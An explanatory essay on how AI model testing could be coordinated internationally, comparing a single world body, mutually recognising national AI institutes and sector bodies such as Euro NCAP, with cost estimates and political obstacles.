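A single world body would give developers one set of tests and one result. ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union have taken a small step towards coordination. ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025) describes their joint commitments, which include paying more attention to human rights when they write standards. None of the three runs a testing service for AI models. A world body that ran one would need governments to share their most sensitive tests, including those on biological weapons, with rival states. It would also be slow to reach agreement, and one leak or bad method would affect every country.

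Physical measurement relies on linked national institutes instead. Since 1999 they have had an arrangement to recognise each other's calibration certificates, which they support by regularly comparing their measurements. A similar arrangement for AI could save a lot of money. Suppose ten countries each want the same 30 models tested every year, at $200,000 per test. Testing every model in every country would cost $60 million a year. If one institute tested each model and a second repeated one test in five, the cost would be $7.2 million.

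Recognition depends on trust, which the AI institutes have not yet earned through enough comparisons. Their reading scores differed by more than nine points, so a developer could have picked the institute whose method suited it. Politics is also an obstacle. The American institute said in February 2026 that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as NIST reported, and China is not a member. Smaller members may also accept results they cannot check. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and letting each lead at least one part of every exercise. This would cost more than letting Singapore or the UK run everything, but it would make the exercises real comparisons.

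Sector bodies know most about how people use a product and what harm its failures cause. Euro NCAP is a good example, although it has the advantage of dealing with one type of product. If hospitals, banks, schools and employers each maintained their own secret tests and reference models, they would pay several times for the same technical work, and a developer that sold one chatbot to all four would face four testing regimes. None of them would be responsible for testing a model's ability to help with cyber attacks.

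Linked institutes could do the shared technical work, including holding the tests and reference models, while sector bodies set acceptance limits and collect incident reports. They would have to agree on who acts if incidents rise while scores stay high, because either the test or the limit could be at fault. Some sectors would also need a new body. Motoring clubs and insurers had money and a reason to want independent crash tests for cars, but job applicants have no organisation of comparable size to pay for tests of hiring software.
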